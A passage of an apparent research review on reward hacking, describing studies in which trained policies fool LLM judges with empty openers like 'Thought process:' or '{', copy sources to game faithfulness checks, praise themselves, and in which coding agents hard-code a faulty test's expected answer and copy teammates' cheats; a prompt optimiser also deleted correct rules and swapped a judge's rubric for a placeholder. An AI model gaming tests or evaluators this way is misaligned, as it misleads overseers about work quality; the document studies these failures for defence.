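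Aouad and colleagues tested this with up to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter reward model, choosing among as many as 8,192 answers to each request. The peak gain did grow roughly with the square root of log *M*. For the smallest reward model, log *M* itself fitted almost equally well (R² of 0.990, compared with 0.992), while a straight line in *M* fitted badly (0.571). It is therefore clearer that each extra comparison helps less than that the exact formula is right. They tested selection and reweighting of existing answers, and leave the training of a policy to future work.

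Training also exploits the errors of evaluators that write out their reasoning. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) found that these evaluators were more accurate on fixed test sets than evaluators that gave only a verdict, but usually produced worse policies. Some half-trained evaluators also worked better as a source of reward than the finished versions. Making the evaluator larger improved the policy, even when the evaluator was already larger than the policy.

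All of these studies used another model to judge true quality. Their curves therefore show how the two models' scores diverge, but not any bias that both models share.

### Empty answers that pass

With a language model judge, the large errors can be crude. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a training run on reasoning questions in which the policy's answers suddenly shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. The policy had stopped solving the problems and was writing only openers such as "Solution" or "Thought process:". The judge, Qwen2.5-72B, kept marking these openers as correct even though it was given the correct answer for comparison.

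The researchers then gave ten empty answers to a range of judges. Some were opening phrases in various languages, and others were a single punctuation mark or a blank space. The table shows how often each judge accepted them on one set of questions covering many subjects.

| Judge | Average for the ten strings | Worst string |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 66.2% | 79.7% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 51.4% | 70.5% |
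| GPT-4o | 10.4% | 28.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 9.0% | 15.7% |
| o1 | 0.9% | 3.4% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.7% | 4.1% |

Using a larger model did not prevent these errors. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen model accepted far more empty answers than the 7-billion-parameter one. Training a model specifically as a verifier did not always prevent them either. General-Verifier, which was trained this way, accepted a blank space as the answer to 66.8% of problems in a maths test.

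To fix this fault, Zhao and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini answer 20,000 questions step by step and kept only the first sentence of each answer. These sentences typically introduce the answer without giving any of it. They labelled them all wrong and trained new judges on them together with 160,000 ordinary examples. The 7-billion-parameter judge accepted none of the ten strings on the questions in the table, and its verdicts still agreed closely with people's on 500 ordinary answers (kappa 0.90).

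Most of the resistance on those questions came from the ordinary examples. A judge trained on them alone accepted only 0.1% of the strings. The extra 20,000 examples mattered more on a different set of general reasoning questions, where the judge trained without them accepted "Thought process:" 10.9% of the time and the repaired judge accepted it 2.0% of the time. A larger repaired judge still accepted a lone comma 5.1% of the time. Even these rates matter in training, because a policy that happened to write the comma would earn a reward about once in every 20 attempts, and the policy can also try strings that were not on the list.

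### Copying the source

Some exploits produce sensible text. For example, a retrieval-augmented generator answers questions from documents returned by a search, and developers often use a judge to check that each answer is faithful to those documents. The safest way for the generator to be faithful is to copy text from them.

In *Scrutinizing the Scrutinizer*, Nagori (2026) trained generators with GRPO and a related method. The reward was a simple lexical proxy for the judges' criteria rather than a judge's score, and it gave credit when the answer's words overlapped with the source's. The models learned to copy passages word for word. A faithfulness judge would rate the copied text highly, but on PubMedQA, a set of biomedical research questions, these models averaged 0.21 accuracy, compared with 0.51 for the original model. Across 12 retrained models, those that copied more tended to be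 less accurate (correlation −0.74).

Much of the drop in accuracy occurs because the figures count only answers that the model states itself. Accuracy fell when the model copied text instead of answering, but when it answered first and then copied, the copying only added padding. A development team relying on an average faithfulness score would have trouble noticing these problems. RAGAS Faithfulness, a widely used judge, returned no score for 28% to 41% of the answers from models that copied heavily, compared with 4% to 7% of the original model's answers to the same questions. Its average therefore left out a large share of the copied answers.

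Nagori tested two measures against gaming (cleaning and a penalty for bad formatting) in every combination over six matched sets of runs. The format penalty, a common fix, made the problem worse, raising the copy rate to 0.99 from 0.27 with cleaning alone.

Since the training reward only imitated a judge's criteria, these results don't show what happens when the judge itself supplies the reward. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) comes closer to that case, because its reward came from a checker that tests whether the source supports each sentence. Training with GRPO raised that reward to 98.9, nearly the maximum, but the share of copied sentences nearly doubled, answers shrank from 74 words to 14, and the rate of exactly correct answers fell from 45.5% to 27.6%.

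Blocking one exploit led to others. A KL penalty held copying at its original level, but the answers became shorter and emptier, and the model refused more questions. A penalty for copying reduced it, but the model then declined to answer 64.5% of questions, and 67.4% of its output was vacuous, making no claims that could contradict the source.

Part of the problem is the familiar one of credit assignment. GRPO gives the whole answer a single advantage, so a good sentence also raises the credit for copied or empty sentences in the same answer. The same study therefore proposes scoring each sentence separately and giving positive credit only to those that the model wrote itself and that the source supports.

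### Predicting the first exploit

A judge may have dozens of faults, and developers can't fix them all before training. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tried to predict which one a policy will exploit first. Training can reinforce a trick only if the policy tries it and the judge accepts it. They therefore multiplied the two rates to get the trick's exposure, the number of times it should be rewarded in each training step:

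$$\text{exposure} = N \times \hat p \times \text{FPR}$$

The exposure to a trick is $N \times \hat p \times \mathrm{FPR}$, where $N$ is the number of answers per step, $\hat p$ is the share of the policy's answers that use the trick before training, and FPR (false positive rate) is the share of those answers that the judge wrongly accepts. Suppose a policy writes 256 answers per step. If 2% of them are a lone "{", which the judge accepts 69% of the time, the exposure is 3.5. If 1% are "Thought process:", which it accepts 86% of the time, the exposure is 2.2. The policy is therefore predicted to exploit "{" first, even though the judge accepts "Thought process:" at a higher rate.

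The researchers trained a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on maths problems, and the only reward came from a judge that compared each answer with the correct one. They looked for 14 kinds of empty answer. The untrained model produced only 19 of these in 174,760 answers, so the researchers first fine-tuned it on a mixture of correct and empty answers. For each kind of empty answer, some starting models were given many examples and others few. This separated the effect of the model's existing habits from the effect of the judge's faults.

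The policy exploited the judge's errors in 12 of the 36 main runs, which covered seven judges. Exposure predicted the first trick in all 12, compared with six for the judge's false positive rate alone and two for the policy's habits alone. In six further runs, the researchers planted only two tricks, chosen so that exposure and one of the simpler measures predicted different tricks, and exposure predicted correctly in all six. In four other runs, a rule blocked one trick, as a developer's patch might, and exposure predicted the replacement in three.

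A judge's accuracy on the policy's normal answers was a poor predictor of whether policies would exploit it. One judge was a version of another that had been fine-tuned as a verifier. The fine-tuned judge was more accurate on these answers (97.9%, compared with 93.3% for the original), but it accepted "{" on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the original. Policies exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs on hard problems, but exploited the original in only one.

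Exposure also predicted when a trick would take hold. A trick had typically been rewarded several hundred times before it took hold, so one with twice the exposure took hold in about half the time. No trick in the main runs took hold with an exposure below 1.92. In the runs where the researchers had named the right trick beforehand, it always appeared within the range of steps they had predicted. Measuring the policy's habits took 4,000 sample answers, about 5% of what a single training run produces.

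Every case of exploitation came from a run on hard problems. In a GRPO group of eight answers where the judge accepts only one, that answer gets an advantage of 2.47. If the judge accepts six of the eight, each gets only 0.54. On a hard problem, an answer that exploits the judge's error is often the only one accepted, so training reinforces it strongly. This is a concern because developers often turn to evaluators precisely when a task is hard.

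Exposure predicts only the first exploit. In several runs another trick later replaced the first, and the judge always accepted the later trick more often. Three of these later tricks, all in runs with only two planted tricks, had started with exposures of 0.89 to 1.46. The method also requires someone to think of a trick before measuring it. The newest judge, Qwen3.6-35B, rejected every string on the researchers' list, with one possible exception, but a policy might find something that isn't on the list. Models without planted tricks did not exploit a judge within 300 steps, so the experiments show which mistake comes to dominate once the policy has begun to make several kinds, but not how it begins to make them.

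### Exploits that look like ordinary writing

Some exploits are easy to spot, such as an answer consisting of a single bracket. When judges score essays or medical advice against a rubric, the exploits are often matters of style, and it is hard to tell when improvement ended and exploitation began. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* by deliberately building a known fault into the judging. One judge scored each answer against the rubric, and a second added a bonus of 0.5 if the answer had a particular feature, such as praise for itself. The policy was trained on the total, while the first judge's score showed whether the answers were really getting better.

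The researchers tested four features on two tasks, following instructions (VerInstruct) and answering health questions (HealthBench), with Qwen3-4B as the policy. Exploitation appeared in six of the eight combinations. They counted it as starting once the bonus was clearly inflating the total and the feature had become common among high-scoring answers.

| Task | Feature that earned the bonus | Odds ratio early in training | Step at which exploitation began |
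|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 |
| VerInstruct | A set format | 0.86 | 301 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
| HealthBench | Phrases of blessing | 1.02 | 68 |
| HealthBench | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |

The odds ratio is the odds of the feature appearing in a good answer divided by the odds of it appearing in a bad one, measured over the first 60 steps. If it appears in half of the bad answers (odds of 1) and a third of the good ones (odds of 0.5), the ratio is 0.5. On both tasks, the lower the ratio, the later exploitation began. Wang and colleagues suggest that features found in good answers spread early because training rewards them along with the good work. The table supports a slightly different reading, since no ratio is much above 1. Self-praise appeared mainly in bad answers at first, so the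 part of the reward that tracked answer quality held it back for a while. With only three results for each task, the pattern is tentative and worth checking.

The result complements the work on exposure. A trick's starting frequency matters, but that frequency changes during training, and faster if the trick doesn't interfere with good answers. An exploit that fits naturally into competent writing is therefore likely to appear early, and is also the kind human readers will find hardest to notice.

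Once exploitation had begun, every feature except the set format spread quickly. When asked to use that format, the untrained policy succeeded only 66% of the time, compared with at least 95% for the other features. Changing the size of the bonus barely affected how fast the format spread, so the limiting factor was apparently the policy's ability to produce it.

The damage could outweigh the benefit of training. On HealthBench, the untrained policy scored 42.8. Training without a planted fault raised the score to 47.4, but training with a bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1. Such a decline could easily go unnoticed on a general benchmark. On VerInstruct, the policy that learned to praise itself dropped from 31.7 to 23.7 on a test of instruction following, but rose slightly from 10.3 to 10.5 on Arena-Hard, where another language model compares answers and may also have favoured self-praise.

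These faults were planted, so the experiment doesn't show how many faults a real judge has. It does suggest that developers can find out afterwards when exploitation began. A detection agent that had only the training logs, without the two separate scores, located the start to within 20 steps on average.

### When the judge is right and the rubric is incomplete

A policy can also exploit what a rubric leaves out. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes this from errors by the judge. With weak judges, some of the gains during training disappeared when a panel of three other judges applied the same rubric. Better judges reduced that problem, but strong judges preferred the trained policy when using the rubric and the original policy without it. The trained policy had improved mainly on criteria about whether something is present, such as completeness.

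For example, suppose the rent report's rubric gives points for a table of medians, a comparison with last year and a note on methods. A team can earn every point and still write a long, repetitive report, because no criterion covers repetition. The judge's verdict on each criterion would be correct, so a validation study that compared its verdicts with people's, criterion by criterion, would find no errors.

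*Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a way to watch for judge errors. Every 20 steps, the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family grade the same answers to new questions. The researchers track the difference between the two scores and the share of criteria that the training judge passes and the stronger one fails, a measure of over-crediting. If the training judge passes nine criteria out of ten and the stronger judge rejects three of those nine, the share is 30%. If both judges use the same rubric, though, this check will miss whatever the rubric omits.

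### What carries over to teams

Most of these experiments trained a single policy, and the rest selected among one model's answers. The basic argument about selection applies unchanged to teams, because it depends only on scores and errors. There is also some direct evidence that teams exploit evaluators. The debating agents in *MAPoRL* learned to exploit their verifier until the researchers added penalties, and MAPPA's developers suspected, on weak evidence, that their agents had exploited a bias in the coach.

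Teams may find exploits faster, but this is an inference. A team makes more attempts if the evaluator scores every message instead of only the final report. The rent team sends 27 messages per report, so a training step with 256 reports would give the evaluator 6,912 messages to score. Suppose one message in 5,000 contains a trick that the evaluator accepts 80% of the time. The trick would earn a reward about 1.1 times per step, compared with 0.04 times if the evaluator scored only the 256 reports and the trick were equally common in them.

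This calculation assumes that the agents share their weights, so that each learns from every agent's rewards. If the planner, coder and reviewer have separate weights, each learns only from its own messages and the increase is smaller. A single agent trained on 6,912 scored outputs would have the same exposure as the team. Exposure depends on how many scored attempts each set of weights learns from, and adding agents is only one way to increase that number.

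Agents that share an evaluator can all learn to exploit the same errors. If the coach overrates messages that say "all figures verified", the phrase will raise the scores of both the coder and the reviewer, and if the two share weights, a habit learned in one role can spread to the other. Separate evaluators with different faults would make it less likely that both agents pick up the same habit. None of the experiments on exploitation compared shared and separate evaluators.

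Other features of teams could slow exploitation down. When the whole team gets a single score, a trick in one message is rewarded along with 26 other messages, so the training signal for it is weak. Tricks that need two agents may also be rare at first. Suppose a false claim of verification fools the evaluator only when both the coder and the reviewer make it. If each does so independently 1% of the time, both will do so in only one report in 10,000 at the start of training. Training the agents together could still reinforce the combination once it appeared.

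A KL penalty that developers tuned on one agent could let a team of three pass the point where quality peaks, even if every agent stayed within its own limit. When agents write in turn, the KL divergence of the whole conversation is the sum of the agents' expected divergences over the messages they write, so three agents that each diverge by 2 give the team a divergence of 6. On the invented best-of-n curve, quality is 0.81 at a divergence of 2, just before the peak, and 0.65 at 6, well past it. A real team would have a different curve, and the published curves come from single models.

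## Score inflation and copied cheating without training

A team's behaviour can change even when nobody trains it. A language model's output depends on its weights and on its context, which is all the text it has in front of it. In a team, that text grows with every message. By the fifth draft, the coder may have four earlier drafts, four reviews and four scores in view. If $h_t$ is everything an agent has read by round $t$, its next output comes from

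$$y_t \sim \pi(\,\cdot \mid h_t)$$

The policy π stays the same, but $h_t$ keeps changing and can include the evaluator's scores. An agent can therefore learn during a conversation which responses the evaluator scores highly. If its score rises as a result but the quality that the score is meant to measure does not, researchers call this in-context reward hacking.

Without training, a team of agents can drift from human judgement in two ways. The author and the judge may share a mistake, such as overrating florid prose, and each round of revision then moves the text further in that direction. Or one agent may find an exploit, and its teammates copy it because they can see it. A shared mistake does harm only if the evaluator gives wrong scores, but agents can copy an exploit even when the evaluator correctly rejects it.

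### An essay and its judge

Pan, He and colleagues (2024) studied the shared mistake in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*. One model, either GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 (both since replaced), played both author and judge. The experiment used 23 college application essays written by people. The judge scored each essay from 1 to 10 on qualities such as grammar, depth, detail and style, and gave advice. The author then rewrote the essay, and this cycle ran for five rounds.

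The researchers also hired 23 people with a background in the humanities to apply the same rubric. Three of them graded each essay, and nobody graded two versions from the same series of revisions. The same model also served as an "offline" judge, grading each version separately without seeing the conversation.

With GPT-3.5, the judge and the people gave the original essays similar scores. The judge's scores then rose well above the human scores, which stalled and fell in the last round. The offline judge's scores stayed close to the human scores. It had the same weights as the judge in the conversation, so a preference built into the model cannot explain the inflation by itself, and seeing the conversation must also have contributed.

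Pan and colleagues varied how many earlier rounds each role received as context. When the author and judge both received one round, or both received three, the judge's scores diverged from the human scores, and the gap was larger with three. When one role received three rounds and the other received one, the gap was not statistically significant. With only 23 essays in each setting, a modest gap could have gone undetected.

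The researchers suspect that a shared history leads the two roles to misread the rubric in the same way. One of their published examples suggests a simpler explanation, that a judge that has given advice may partly be scoring whether the author followed it, which a judge outside the conversation can't do. In the example, the judge asked for "deeper reflection on the broader implications" in an essay about leading a school choral speaking team. The author reworded the opening and added two general sentences about leadership at the end, and the score for depth rose from 7 to 9. But the scores were also noisy. When the author returned the same text in the next round, the judge lowered depth to 8 and detail from 9 to 7.

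The effect was weaker with GPT-4. It still gave higher scores than the human raters did, but the human scores also rose in the later rounds. Because GPT-4 was both author and judge, the experiment can't show whether it was better at writing, judging or both.

### What an earlier score does to a judge

A judge that sees the conversation also sees its own earlier scores. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany et al., 2026) tested whether such scores influence new ones. Eight models scored 20 fixed answers from 0 to 5. In one condition, the prompt described the answer as a revision and gave an attempt number and an earlier score. The researchers picked that score at random from those below the pass mark of 4, so it contained no information about the answer.

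Seven of the eight models gave the answers lower average scores when shown this note. GPT-4.1's average fell by 0.41 points. Claude Sonnet 4.5's fell by 0.71, which reduced the share of answers it passed by 22 percentage points. The note could also mislead a judge about a plain fact. On 219 business messages with human labels, showing GPT-4.1 a wrong earlier label reduced its accuracy from 76.3% to 68.5%.

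This shift is in the opposite direction from the one in the essay experiment. Low early scores should have kept the later ones low, so this bias doesn't explain why GPT-3.5's scores rose. A high earlier score might raise the next one, but Kapetanovic and colleagues tested only failing scores. Their results show that a judge's fifth score depends on its first four if it can see them.

### Newer models and separate judges

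Later experiments use newer models but rely much less on human raters. *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (Alexander, 2026) separated the writer from the grader. Each of seven models wrote data science projects, with code and a short paper, and graded projects by all seven. The writer revised its work twice using the grader's marks and comments. The grader saw only the current version.

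The grader's average mark rose from 59% for the first version to 76% for the last. The average mark from the six models other than the writer rose from 58% to 73% for the same work. Most of the gain therefore also appeared in marks from models outside the exchange, although one of the six was usually the grader that had given the feedback. This is consistent with the essay experiment, where scores from a judge that had not seen the conversation showed little inflation.

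Alexander also had the writers revise twice with the same time and tools but no feedback. The table shows the average marks from the six other models.

| Writer | First version | Revised without feedback | Revised with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 93% | 93% | 94% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 90% | 92% | 93% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 77% | 78% | 87% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 63% | 81% | 86% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62% | 70% | 71% |
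| GLM-5.3 Flash | 14% | 31% | 36% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4% | 8% | 45% |
| All writers | 58% | 65% | 73% |

A developer who compared only the first and last marks would credit the feedback with all 15 points, although the writers gained 7 of them by working longer. Small changes in a mark may also be noise. About half of the changes in the last round were no larger than the differences between repeated marks from the same grader on the same project.

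The models gave their own final projects about 9 points more than the other graders did. Some of this was general leniency, because the models that were generous to themselves tended to be generous to everyone. Claude Haiku 4.5 overrated its own work by 37 points, which looks more like a failure to notice as a grader the mistake it made as an author. Fifteen of its 21 first projects got zero because they presented invented data as real. When Alexander planted the same fault in a good project, the other six graders gave it zero and Haiku gave it 100%. But Haiku was inconsistent, and gave zero to the first version in all three runs where it graded itself.

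No people rated the revised projects, and some serious errors barely lowered the graders' marks. For example, planting a false main finding in the good project lowered its average mark from 95% to 92%. On 56 student projects, the graders' marks correlated with those of human teaching assistants at 0.46 to 0.74, and most graders were much harsher than the assistants.

*Review Arcade* (Hatzel, Steindl and Strich, 2026) used one model as both reviewer and editor, but the reviewer again saw only the current version. After ten rounds of purely cosmetic edits to 984 research papers, 36% of the scores had risen and 22% had fallen. When the model reviewed the unedited papers again, 27% rose and 28% fell, so the edits had a real but small effect. Letting the editor fabricate evidence didn't raise scores further. Without human reviews of the edited papers, we can't tell whether the edits made them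 clearer or merely suited the reviewer.

Two other studies leave the same question open. In *Vibe Patenting* (2026), four rounds of revision guided by a judge raised the average score it gave patent drafts from 5.43 to 6.71, but revision without the judge's report reached 6.33. The paper warns against assuming that professionals would see equal improvements. In *LLM-REVal* (2025), a small human check of 22 research papers and their revised versions looked at whether the revisions had dealt with the reviewers' criticisms. The result was consistent with the higher scores that language models gave the revisions. Some of the gain was therefore probably real, although a paper can answer every criticism and still be no better overall.

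Using a different model as the judge doesn't guarantee accurate scores either. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) had judges choose among sets of 16 programs and used unit tests to check which ones worked. Its measure of over-crediting was 0.59 when Qwen3-1.7B judged its own programs and still 0.38 when the larger Qwen3-8B judged them. Judges from two other model families rejected too many programs under strict instructions, but accepted too many when one word was changed to make the instructions lenient.

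### Prompts rewritten to suit the judge

Score inflation that arises within a conversation can end with it, unless an agent saves what it has learned. Wahi (2026) points out in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that a misleading explanation may spoil one answer, while a misleading instruction in a shared prompt can affect a whole class of later answers.

Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, reports how this happened in working systems that review contracts and code. In these systems, an optimiser agent rewrites another agent's prompt, an evaluator scores the results, and a program keeps whichever version of the prompt scores higher.

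One judge checked whether an agent's explanations of faulty contract clauses matched those of human reviewers. The optimiser instructed the agent to begin every explanation with stock wording full of the judge's preferred terms. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent became no more precise at identifying faults. The test sets of this kind had fewer than 20 cases each. At that size, 23.1% can only be 3 out of 13, and no score out of 13 comes to 80.0%, so the number of cases counted must also have changed.

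Wahi's team also rewrote a judge's prompt to make it agree with people. The judge scored code quality from 1 to 5, and on a subset of 15 code directories it gave the same score as human experts 80% of the time. On the full set of 54, agreement was 51.9%. If the 15 were part of the 54, the judge matched 12 of them and only 16 of the other 39, or 41%. Tuning on a few examples can make a judge look better than it is, but some of the drop may reflect labelling errors, because people labelled only the 15 directories and a model adjusted to imitate their scores labelled the rest.

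The optimiser also adapted to errors unrelated to a judge's preferences. A fault in the data pipeline marked some contracts as acceptable even though they lacked required tax clauses. The optimiser then deleted the correct tax rules from the agent's prompt, because the agent lost points whenever it applied them. In an early prototype, the optimiser replaced a judge's entire rubric with a placeholder. The program couldn't read the judge's output, so it recorded a 3 for everything. That score happened to be closer to the human average than the judge's real scores were, so the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the optimiser selected the placeholder.

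These are field observations from single runs with one family of models, so they show that such failures occur but not how often.

### Copying a teammate's cheat

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, November 2026) reported 17 experiments on the other route, copying. Vaid preregistered them, fixing the design and main analysis in advance. They involved 20,111 agents, counting each agent once per round it took part in.

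Each agent received a programming problem in which one test expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed that test. The instructions told agents not to bypass the tests or write code for particular test inputs, and to report any task they could not complete. Agents could stay honest by handing in a correct program and accepting the failed test, or by reporting that the test was wrong. They counted as cheating if they got their code past the faulty test, for instance by hard-coding the wrong answer it expected. In most experiments with teams, agents could open a shared record of their teammates' code, labelled "accepted" if it had passed the tests and "rejected" if it hadn't.

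Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. In teams whose record grew over three rounds, 94% of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. This comparison probably exaggerates the effect of seeing a cheat, because agents are more prone to cheat on some problems than others, and the records for those problems are more likely to contain a cheat.

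Other experiments avoided this problem by planting the record. The table shows how many agents cheated in one of these experiments. Each figure is based on 78 agents.

| Model | No accepted cheat in the record | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

A single accepted cheat made a large difference to all three models. Luna's 44% in the first column is probably due to a sentence telling agents that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. Starting from an empty record, 30 of 68 Luna agents cheated when working alone with that sentence, compared with 4 of 68 when working in teams without it.

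Vaid then kept the cheat the same but added a note to the record that an audit had reversed the acceptance. The share of agents that cheated fell from 96% to 68%, so the "accepted" label seems to work partly as permission. But even a rejected cheat shows an agent how to pass a test that no correct program can pass, and most agents still copied it.

A better evaluator did not stop the copying either. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and rejected 171 of 172 cheats. Of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record, 59 (34%) cheated. This experiment had no comparison group with an empty record, so we don't know how many of them would have cheated anyway. In other experiments, agents that saw no cheat still cheated about 6% or 44% of the time, depending on whether their instructions included the sentence about acceptance.

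To test how far cheating could spread from one agent, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw its six neighbours' code from the previous round, without labels. One planted agent always cheated and 64 planted agents were always honest. On one problem, the share of cheating agents grew from 11% to 30% over three more rounds when the honest agents stayed silent. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Team size does not explain this, since only 2 of 314 agents cheated in separate teams of 7 or 256 with an empty record. Frustration may explain a little of it, because 14% cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail. The problem clearly mattered, since none of the 3,055 agents given a different one cheated.

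Warnings from honest agents helped most when they came before the cheat was accepted. After a chat message that named the faulty test and the rule, 20% of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, but 82% copied one labelled as accepted. In the networks, warnings kept the cheating rate at 12%, compared with 30% without them.

Cheating carried over much more within a conversation than through notes. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on 70% of new problems in the same conversation, compared with 32% for agents that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, it cheated on 39% of problems if the first agent had seen an accepted cheat and 32% if the first agent had started with an empty record.

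### Why some models copy and others don't

Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in Vaid's experiments. It reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. About 80% of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Luna, so the headline rates mostly describe that model.

*Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) found almost the opposite pattern between the two companies' models. Hu and colleagues trained small models until the models cheated by interfering with the way tests ran, then showed the resulting code to 14 other models, whose weights stayed fixed. After seeing ten examples from one of the cheating models, Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in 85% of its submissions, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 77%, Claude Opus 5 in 17% and GPT-5.5 in 0.4%. With examples of a different cheat, the rate for Opus 4.7 was only 19%. Hu and colleagues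 suggest that models copied the first cheat more often because it looked like ordinary test code that a programmer might reuse.

The two studies used different model versions and different cheats, so they don't support a ranking of companies. A low cheating rate can also mean that a model didn't know how to carry out the cheat. That can't explain the result for Claude Opus 5.5, because it reported the fault each time, which shows that it understood the problem.

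Hu and colleagues also passed code along a chain of agents that had not been trained to cheat. Each agent read $k$ solutions that had passed the tests and then wrote its own. Suppose a small share $x$ of the passing solutions are cheats. An agent sees one with a probability of about $kx$. If it then cheats successfully with probability $\theta$, and agents normally solve the task honestly with probability $u$, the share of cheats among the next passing solutions is roughly

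$$x' \approx \frac{k\,\theta}{u}\,x$$

With five solutions to read and a 5% chance of copying, the share of cheating solutions shrinks to about a third at each step if agents can solve 80% of the tasks (0.25/0.8 = 0.31). If they can solve only 20%, it grows by a quarter (0.25/0.2 = 1.25). The experiments fit this pattern. Honest solutions diluted the cheats across the full set of tasks, but on hard tasks cheating persisted in several models after the original cheater had left the chain. In some chains of Gemini 3.1 Pro agents, justifications for the cheat in the code also became more frequent and more persuasive.

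### From a faulty test to human preference

Vaid's experiments took scores from a defective test or a reviewer looking for cheats, while Hu and colleagues used tests that agents could tamper with. Neither study used an evaluator that predicts what people prefer, so their copying rates can't be applied to such evaluators. Copying could still occur with them, because it requires only a record that agents can read and something in it that appears to work.

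Suppose the rent team's judge mistakenly approves the first part of a report because it contains the phrase "all figures verified". The coder can see the approved text when it writes the other four parts, and may copy the phrase into all of them.

Several conditions would differ from those in the coding experiments. Good reports often pass without any trick, which should slow the spread of tricks. But agents can copy a phrase more easily than a programming exploit, and no instruction forbids them to sound confident. A teammate might not recognise the phrase as a problem, so nobody would post a warning. Only human ratings could show that the later parts had become worse.

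Developers could tell the two mechanisms apart by changing what each agent sees. If hiding the conversation from the judge brings its scores back towards human ratings, the shared history was inflating them. If the coder stops using the phrase when it no longer sees approved drafts, it was copying the phrase from them. A judge built on a different model might correct the inflation, but Vaid's reviewer experiment suggests that accurate verdicts alone would not reliably stop the copying.

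## Keeping evaluators in line with human judgement

Showing a judge only the current draft, without the conversation, can stop a shared history from inflating its scores, but the judge can still be wrong about the draft. Developers have tried combining several evaluators, improving the criteria and watching for reward hacking during training. They need more human ratings to tell whether any of this has brought the scores closer to human judgement.

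### Combining several evaluators

Yang and colleagues, who object to squeezing several qualities into one score, proposed an alternative in November 2025 called Collaborative Reward Modeling. Several specialists assess each output, and an aggregator merges their assessments into one reward. A Quality Assessor judges the reasoning, a Data Optimizer penalises redundant steps, a Data Analyzer watches the reward statistics for signs of instability, and a Data Synthesizer supplies altered examples as extra training material. The main part of the reward is a weighted sum:

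$$w_1 A + w_2 S + w_3 F + w_4 C - w_5 P$$

$A$ measures whether the answer is correct, $S$ how closely the text resembles a reference answer, $F$ whether it follows the required format, $C$ whether it sets out its steps clearly, and $P$ how much it repeats itself. The researchers tuned the weights $w_1$ to $w_5$ by experiment. With illustrative weights of 1 for accuracy and 0.5 for repetition, a correct solution with a repetition score of 0.8 would earn 0.6 from those two terms, while a correctness check alone would give it 1. The aggregator then combines this sum with other scores, such as how much the specialists agree.

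The researchers trained a very small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on maths problems. It solved 19.6% of the GSM8K test after ordinary training with GRPO, 22.2% with two specialists, 22.9% with three and 29.9% with all four. Most of the gain came with the Data Synthesizer, which adds training material as well as a score, so the gain may not show the value of having more evaluators. The untrained model solved only 0.08%, or about one problem in the test, which suggests that it rarely wrote its answers in the required format. Some of the improvement may come from learning that format.

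Results were worse on RewardBench, where the version with four specialists scored below ordinary GRPO on chat (0.182 against 0.190), safety (0.527 against 0.553) and reasoning (0.610 against 0.659), and slightly above it only on harder chat questions. Yang and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the method improves reasoning without harming conversation or safety. No people rated the outputs. In *SOTOPIA-RL*, adding two more dimensions to the reward raised the judge's ratings much more than people's, so a reward that covers more dimensions doesn't necessarily match human judgement better.

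In *Rationale Matters*, Qiu, Guan and colleagues (March 2026) ran a more direct test of combining evaluators. They trained a reward model, Proxy-GRM, which looks at an image, a question and two answers, writes a rubric and picks the better answer. A second model, the proxy, reads the rubric and makes its own choice. The rubric earns +1 if the proxy picks the answer the dataset marks as preferred and −1 if it doesn't. The researchers then averaged the rewards from several proxies, trying all ten combinations of two or three from a set of four. The table shows how often the trained reward model chose correctly on VL-RewardBench, a set of 1,247 pairs of answers.

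| Proxy used in training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 69.53% |
| No proxy | 72.17% |
| General model, 3 billion parameters | 72.25% |
| General model, 32 billion parameters | 74.02% |
| Model trained to apply rubrics, 7 billion parameters | 75.22% |
| Average of the last two | 62.71% |

The last row was the best of the ten combinations. Averaging two proxies that each helped on their own did serious harm. Qiu and colleagues suggest that the proxies often disagreed, so the averaged reward was close to noise.

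Averaging helps when evaluators make different mistakes. Suppose people would rate a rent report 6 out of 10. One judge likes its confident tone and gives it 8, while another dislikes its tables and gives it 5. The average is 6.5, closer to the human rating than either score. If both judges like the confident tone and give it 8, so does the average. For *m* judges whose errors all have variance σ² and whose errors correlate at ρ, the variance of the average error is

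$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{m}\right)$$

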